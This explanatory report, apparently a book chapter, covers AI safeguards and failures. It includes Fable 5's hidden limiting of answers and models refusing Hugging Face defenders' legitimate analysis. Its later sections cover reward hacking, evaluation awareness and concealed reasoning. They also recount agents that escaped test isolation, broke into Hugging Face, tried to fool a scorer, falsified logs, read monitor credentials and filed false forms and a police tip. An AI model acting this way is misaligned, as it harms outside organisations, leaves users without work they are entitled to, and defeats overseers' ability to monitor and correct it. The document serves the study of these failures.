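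According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a conversation falls back from Fable 5 to a weaker model, users see a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users who would rather not receive a weaker answer can set the conversation to pause instead.

The classifiers also check files and web pages that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. An attacker might be able to plant text that triggers a switch where an agent will find it.

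Developers whose software uses the model directly have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the web's standard success code along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the code would treat the block as a normal reply, so the failure would be unrevealed.

Anthropic's safeguards for its later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block some requests outright (fail-closed) and send others to a fallback model (fail-soft). According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the safeguards block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, while Opus 5.5 passes sensitive biology questions to Opus 5.

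### A degraded mode that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had one restriction that users could not see. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a passage in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. According to the passage, the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user.

Hiding a safeguard has some value against people who break the rules, because someone who knows it has been triggered can rephrase the request until it passes. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's defence that the restriction avoided helping the actors most willing to violate its terms. But honest users could not tell a deliberate restriction from a model error, so a researcher might have spent days looking for a bug in their own code or published a comparison based on weakened answers.

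After protests, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made these fallbacks visible. This follows Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, but it also makes the safeguard easier to probe. The company now partly offsets this by charging for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive.

### Limiting what an error can do

Thresholds and classifiers work only if something detects the problem. Designers can also limit the damage from undetected errors, which matters most for agents because they take actions as well as answer questions. One way is to limit an agent's permissions, which works much like Leveson's passive safeguards. An agent that schedules meetings needs access to a calendar but not to the payroll, and without payroll access it cannot change anyone's salary by mistake. Something outside the model has to enforce this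 limit, because the model may not reliably follow an instruction to leave the payroll alone.

Designers can also make actions reversible. An agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, save emails as drafts, or work on a copy of a database. The agent can ask a person before taking actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a supplier or sending confidential data outside the company.

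Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, 50 of them irreversible, and gets 1 per cent of each kind wrong. Without review, it makes an irreversible mistake about once every two weeks. If a person checks those 50 actions and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, an irreversible mistake gets through about once every ten weeks. At a minute each, these checks take less than an hour a week. Checking all 1,000 actions would take nearly 17 hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving them without reading them.

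The agent would still make nine or ten reversible mistakes a week, and people can undo only the ones they notice in time. If the recycle bin empties after 30 days, a mistaken deletion discovered on day 40 is permanent. Some actions are also harder to reverse than they look. For example, deleting a published document does not remove copies other people have made.

Handing over to a person works only if the person has time to understand the situation. The autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 reached its limit before the captain took control. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic, requires the car to warn the driver before handing over control. If the driver has not responded after at least 10 seconds, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop. An office agent can usually wait much longer, provided somebody is responsible for the request and the unfinished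 task does no harm in the meantime.

### When the safe response does harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her too. It stopped, then drove on to pull over, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

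The taxi was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact as a safe response. This often reduces the danger, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash and block ambulances. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. They found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had not recognised that a person was under the car.

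The taxi chose its safe state using the same perception system that had just misread the collision. Active safeguards have this weakness, and it was worse here because the car had to move to reach the safe state. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. Staying put has its own risks, but it does not require the car to detect what is underneath it.

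Cruise's response also made the failure harder to see. Its first public account left out the dragging. Staff played video of the crash in meetings with regulators but did not always point out what happened after the impact, and connection problems interrupted some of the showings. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash.

A refusal can also do harm. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. To analyse the attack with AI, Hugging Face's staff had to give a model large amounts of the attackers' real commands and code. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the commercial models they tried blocked these requests because the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*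 (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face did not say how long the refusals had delayed its staff, so the harm may have been small. A company without the skills or hardware to run its own model would have been worse off. The security executive Randolph Barr, quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, pointed out that the attacking agent faced no usage restrictions.

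Falling back to a weaker model does not solve this if that model also refuses. Designers of building exits deal with a similar conflict by giving people inside different rights from people outside. Anthropic lets security organisations apply for fewer restrictions, which helps those that apply before an attack. Hugging Face similarly advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

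### Do alignment techniques fail together?

The designs described so far mostly limit what a model does once it has been built. Alignment techniques try to make the model behave as people intend. Many developers plan to combine several techniques, so that one still works when another fails. But as with redundant sensors, a shared cause can make several fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such causes in seven techniques.

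Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system following written rules, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

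Dung and Mai then asked whether each of seven conditions could defeat each technique. The table counts their verdicts.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model applies its alignment training dangerously in new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
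| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes much wider misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

The three feedback techniques are the cheapest to use, but they share five of these conditions. Combining them may therefore add little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with them, but Dung and Mai expect both to be expensive or less capable, so competing companies may not adopt them.

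They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because only the first condition in the table clearly defeats both. But this reasoning considers each condition separately. If AI systems colluded and had also learned early to fake good behaviour, the collusion could defeat debate and the faking could defeat representation engineering. Both conditions could easily arise together, since a model that deceives its developers has a reason to cooperate with others that do the same.

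Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and based their verdicts on published research and their own reasoning, not experiments. The verdicts do not estimate how likely a condition is or how often a technique would fail under it, so nobody can calculate a combined risk from them. Some verdicts also conflict with the paper's discussion, which says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, while the table marks it as safe from both. The broad finding that the cheapest techniques have overlapping failure conditions does not depend on those entries.

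The study also leaves out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a badly aligned model. Dung and Mai consider these promising because they work so differently. An agent without access to the payroll cannot change it, whether its training failed through deception or bad feedback.

### Avoiding the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lukas Gloor uses "fail-safe" differently, for cases where alignment has already failed and people have lost control of AI. In *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (2016), he argues that even among futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity, some could contain vastly more suffering than others. He wants researchers to identify the futures people would least want and find ways to avoid them. This might be much easier than getting everything right, and he thinks people with different moral views could agree on it. An engineer would not call the result fail-safe,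 because human extinction is not an acceptable level of harm. It is closer to the jet engine designed to fall off before it destroys the wing, although nobody can rehearse losing control of AI the way engineers can test an engine mount.

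## What can AI evaluations learn from failures?

An AI evaluation works much like Boeing's fault injection tests. Evaluators put a model in a situation where it might misbehave to see whether it does. For example, they give an agent an impossible programming task and check whether it admits this or claims to have finished. If it lies in a test, nobody relies on the lie, and the developers can still change the model. But the harm stays small only if the agent stays inside the test environment, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation.

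### What makes a result informative

An evaluation is informative if competing explanations of a model's behaviour predict different results. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model tends to lie about unfinished work, and they give it the impossible task once. A model with this tendency would lie 60 per cent of the time. A model without it would make a false claim 2 per cent of the time, through simple confusion. If the model makes a false claim, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it has the tendency:

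(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.078 ≈ 0.77

If the model honestly reports that it could not finish, the probability becomes:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 0.04 / 0.922 ≈ 0.04

The failure raises the probability that the model has the tendency from 10 to 77 per cent, because a false claim is 30 times as likely from a model with the tendency as from one without it. The pass lowers the probability only to about 4 per cent, because an honest report is about two and a half times as likely from a model without the tendency as from one with it. If both kinds of model lied equally often, the developers would learn nothing from either result.

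Evaluators can sometimes tell two explanations apart by changing one detail of a test. OpenAI did this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a study of how its model o3 reasoned about tests at different stages of training. In one version of a scenario, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold, and in the other, that they would not deploy it if it scored below the threshold. The model was told in both versions that it was in an evaluation.

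The model's mentions of evaluations increased only in the version where doing well would block deployment. If training had simply made the model mention evaluations more often, the mentions should have increased in both versions, so its reasoning about the test depended on the consequences of doing well.

### Putting up bumpers

Developers also need a plan for what to do after a model fails. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, proposes one for AI systems about as capable as human experts. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay assumes that developers will not soon understand alignment well enough to get it right by design, but that they can catch a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against their intentions, and try again. The process has five steps:

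1. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with the methods they already have.
2. At several points during training, they look for signs of misalignment with many different methods. These include studying the model's internal workings and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they find a sign, they look for its approximate cause, for instance by reading training records or testing earlier versions of the model.
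4. They return to a stage of training before the problem arose, change what seems to have caused it and train again.
5. When the model shows no more signs, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign at this point sends them back to the third step.

If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developers are supposed to change plans and explain why alignment seems so hard.

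Anthropic reports that its tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning that the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. The company adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it before release.

Without the third and fourth steps, developers could train away a symptom and leave its cause in place. Returning to an earlier stage lets them fix the cause.

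According to the essay, no single method is reliable enough, but about half a dozen good ones should catch any dangerous model of this kind. That depends on the methods failing independently, as redundant sensors should. Anthropic recommends that a red team deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past all the methods at once. If the team succeeds, the methods are inadequate, but if it fails, that is only weak evidence of safety, because the team can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

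### Selecting for models that pass

The main objection to this plan, which appears in the essay itself, is that repeated attempts may select for a model that is still misaligned but no longer shows the signs. Suppose the tests together catch 90 per cent of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of training attempts produce a good model, developers need about two attempts on average to get a pass, and the model that passes has a 9 per cent chance of being misaligned. If only 1 attempt in 100 produces a good model, they need about nine attempts, and that chance rises to 91 per cent.

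A long run of failures is therefore a reason to doubt the model that eventually passes. The risk could be higher than this calculation suggests, because the developers adjust their training in response to the tests. Each adjustment may make the next model less likely to show signs of misalignment even if it is no better aligned, so the tests may then catch fewer than 90 per cent of misaligned models.

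Anthropic replies that developers who need many attempts should find new tests and introduce them late, as additional checks. Suppose a new test catches 90 per cent of the misaligned models that passed the others. In the harder case, a model that also passes the new test has about a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, down from 91 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the risk is still too high to release the model. A reserved test also loses its value once developers use its results to adjust the model, because it then becomes part of the loop of testing and adjustment.

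The essay suggests that developers with excellent tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much loss, while those with only two or three tests could go wrong after a handful of attempts. It offers no measurements for either figure and says it will be hard to be confident. It also predicts that the approach will start to fail for systems that reason much better than people, since they might find ways past the tests that no human red team had considered.

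### When a model recognises the test

Reserved tests help less if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, so an officer in a marked car learns little about how they usually drive.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of its alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. A later OpenAI study looked for the source of this habit in a stretch of o3's training that came before any safety training and rewarded the model for solving difficult problems. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

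The model was not being trained on alignment tests at the time, and the rate at which it mentioned oversight on ordinary tests of ability stayed at zero. OpenAI also checked whether the model was mentioning oversight more often just because it was writing more. In one scenario, it mentioned oversight more often even though its reasoning stayed about the same length. Rewarding a model for high scores may encourage it to work out how the scoring works, and that habit can carry over to tests of its behaviour.

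These figures count only what the model wrote down. It may also have recognised tests without mentioning it, and some of its guesses about what a test rewarded were wrong. Awareness did not always lead to good behaviour. In several scenarios, the model reasoned a great deal about oversight but still misbehaved as often as before.

Evaluation awareness limits what developers can learn from repeating a test. In the example of the impossible task, ten honest reports in a row would lower the probability that the model tends to lie from 10 per cent to about 1 in 70,000, if the runs were independent. But suppose that half of the models with this tendency would recognise the test every time and behave honestly. Ten honest reports would then lower the probability only to about 5.3 per cent, and a thousand more would barely change it, because recognition is a common cause that makes every run miss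 the problem.

Developers can make tests look more like real work, or build them from real tasks. They can also monitor ordinary use for reasoning about oversight or scoring. OpenAI found such reasoning in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of its staff's recent coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The samples involved different models, so the rates are not comparable.

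### Training that hides failures

Developers know about evaluation awareness mainly from reasoning models' chains of thought, the intermediate steps the models write. Research in 2025 found that penalising a model for writing a plan to cheat in these steps can teach it to conceal the bad reasoning. Because the penalty applies to what the model writes, the model can avoid it either by changing its behaviour or by leaving the plan out. OpenAI warns that training directly against a model's reasoning about oversight carries the same risk.

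Another of OpenAI's scenarios shows how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. The model had to record readings that exceeded a permitted limit, and OpenAI tested whether it would falsify them. Between the end of the problem-solving training and the release of o3, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of runs. The share of runs in which the model wrote about oversight or scoring also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have continued to reason about oversight without writing it down. Both explanations fit these results, and OpenAI is still working on a way to tell them apart.

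In the impossible programming task, by contrast, safety training only slightly reduced the share of runs with reasoning about oversight, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. The developers can at least still see this reasoning, even though the result looks worse.

Developers can also penalise a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's discovery that automatic graders could read some models' reasoning while scoring their work. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8 per cent of one kind of training for three of its models.

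OpenAI found that letting graders see the model's reasoning had no measurable effect on their scores, and that a general measure of how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour had stayed about the same. Redwood, a research group that works on controlling AI systems, thought this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern, but described damage that both checks could miss. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in only 1 in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the average score would barely move, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The developers would then have lost evidence of a problem without knowing that the evidence had existed. Redwood put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 per cent.

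### A measurement that failed in public

People can also learn from an evaluation that fails as a measurement, if the evaluators report the failure openly. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

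The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring these attempts has a defect. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Such tasks were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

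METR published all three estimates and wrote that none was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate. Readers would then have concluded that the model was less capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached at least 16 hours.

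METR also disclosed the limits of its independence. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said that this review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

The cheating spoiled the estimate of the model's ability but revealed a good deal about its behaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. It credited the company with monitoring its models widely and avoiding training against their reasoning. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model had already told another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

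### Fewer warnings from a newer model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months later, and its results closely fit METR's concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

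The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices, so a drop in flags could mean either a better model or a weaker monitor. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 8 of those 10. If a newer model gets 4 flags, it may have misbehaved 5 times with the monitor as effective as before, or 10 times with the monitor half as effective.

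Evaluators can test the monitor on misbehaviour they have arranged themselves to tell whether a drop in flags comes from better behaviour or a less effective monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. This confirms that the monitors can miss misbehaviour, but not that Astra hides it without being told to. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so the improvement may well be real. But half as many flags is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if the monitor were equally effective on both models.

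OpenAI had been more hopeful about this kind of monitoring. In December 2025 it reported that training at the scale then in use did not seem to make models' reasoning much harder to monitor. In March 2026 it described models' difficulty in controlling their written reasoning as reassuring. By September it was calling for ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company now measures how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that rewards a model for its results. The company is aiming for a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument like those that nuclear and aviation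 engineers prepare, though it admits that AI developers cannot yet make one as rigorous.

### Failures that do not repeat

Diagnosing a failure is easiest when developers can make it happen again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how consistent models' failures are. Their study, part of a research programme at Anthropic, splits a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

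Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 20 milligrams. A model that always outputs 23 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that outputs 17 half the time and 23 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model is wrong in the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

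In most of their experiments, the researchers gave each question or task to a model at least 30 times. The models, current in the summer of 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more scattered.

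As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the errors became slightly more scattered or showed no clear trend.

Scattered failures should be harder to reproduce and diagnose, although the study did not measure this. If a model always fails a task, a developer can change one thing and rerun the task to see whether the failure disappears. If the model fails in 1 run out of 50, the developer needs about 35 repeats for an even chance of seeing the failure again, and the next failure may have a different cause. Evaluators need to keep a full record of every run because the one that failed may be their only example.

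However, scattered failures can be easier to correct. Averaging nine independent answers from the second model in the drug example would reduce its variance from 9 to 1, but the first model's answer would still be 23. Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions that averaging reduces variance. They note that averaging is impractical for agents taking irreversible actions.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the measurements do not support this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on an online forum, points out that a model that hardly ever errs can still score as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, and that such a model could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The post also argues that most of the experiments found larger models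 to be at least as consistent as smaller ones. A member of the research team replied, agreeing that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and the consistency of its errors as inconsistent.

Another criticism is that the method misses some failures. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a model whose answers stay consistent with one another while gradually moving away from the truth. Kinne has a commercial interest, as she founded a company with a method for detecting this. The method discussed here would detect such drift as bias, but only where the right answer is known, and many of the questions people ask AI systems at work do not come with a right answer.

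## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 reveal, and what warnings came first?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do, and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble for about six weeks before the isolation failed.

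### Signs in May and June

According to OpenAI, the trouble started on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried to get online, but failed. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note on an internal service asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

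By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly using what they had learned from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some agents going online without permission.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

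A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline on 5 July and closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way online and started a new message board.

Three groups of staff saw part of the problem, but OpenAI writes that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is still reviewing how it handles such incidents, and its account of 27 June states the decision without explaining it. One plausible reason is that staff expect hacking in a hacking test, so an agent probing a network did not stand out,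 much as one more anomaly did not stand out on the Space Shuttle.

The July repair also addressed the software weakness but not the agents' behaviour. The research model that did most of the damage had been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were available. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended means. If the model had learned to look for ways round obstacles, it would have looked for another route when one was closed.

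### Who detected the break-in

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's systems. While investigating, staff found login details for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face replied on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those logins and that its own inquiry had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

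The activity that set off this alarm was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the attack. But Hugging Face already had the server's name and might have traced the attack on its own.

The monitoring was also not independent enough of the agents. Axios reports that the agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An agent that can tamper with its monitoring is a common cause of two failures: its own misbehavior and the failure to detect it. OpenAI concluded that companies need several independent controls and should expect models to attack them.

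### What the outside investigators established

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days on its premises and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. It reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

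The investigators also found that many of the agents had been told to exploit a security flaw that could not be exploited. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym required by other means. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check the agents were trying to evade.

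Cooperating made the agents more capable. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gathered information for the rest, and the group reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board.

Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR checked contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Investigators of an AI incident may therefore have to check whether the agent has altered its logs, whereas aircraft accident investigators can normally trust the flight recorder.

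### What the investigation left open

OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the training episodes in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The researchers therefore could not assess why staff had missed the early signs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm its claims.

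The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for the work. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected how it handled drafting and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

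Nobody outside OpenAI has established why the model behaved as it did. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and that for the most thorough inquiries METR also suggests retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

The full extent of the agents' activity was also unclear in August. In September, Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had confirmed another case, in which a swarm of agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. Days later, independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites that the company had not disclosed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI also confirmed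 in September that its agents had meddled with websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Other companies start looking

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

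In one case, the model Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name and got into a database of several hundred customer or business records. In another, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

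In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in among transcripts that its search of 141,006 test runs had skipped. An early version of Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter picked out. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

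Anthropic found milder cases when it widened its criteria. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing data restrictions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives two examples. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to its practice copy. Haiku 4.5, asked to try example tasks on randomly chosen pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it.

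The largest known batch of forms went to the US State Department. According to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative news site PJ Media, an Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another followed in May 2026. The department processed none of them. The White House said in a statement, quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, that the cases involving government systems were discovered in late September.

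| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, 9 days after the start | The same day |
| Anthropic, three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July, about 3 months after the earliest | 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January 2026 | August, about 7 months later | By 9 September |
| Anthropic, visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026, about 13 months after the first batch | 8 October |
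| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September, 72 days later | 7 October |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the failures. Once it knew about a case, it usually told those affected within days or a couple of weeks, though the Philadelphia police still called the total delay "unacceptable". The company had been reviewing only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, so most failures stayed hidden until something prompted a search. A full scan every month would cut the average time to discovery to about two weeks, half the interval between scans, provided the scan detected the failure.

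Soon after OpenAI's report, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during its cyber tests. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists OpenAI's agents in the same case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, not through a misconfiguration. The model was again running without its usual cyber safeguards.

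METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside those evaluations. Anthropic's first search shows why such early results are provisional.

Still, word of these cases spread faster than it did before Three Mile Island, when a warning from one plant failed to reach another in 18 months. Anthropic started looking two days after a competitor's announcement and had results within another day.

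### Anthropic's explanation changes

Anthropic at first thought the three break-ins by its models were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and they wrote that they believed it. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

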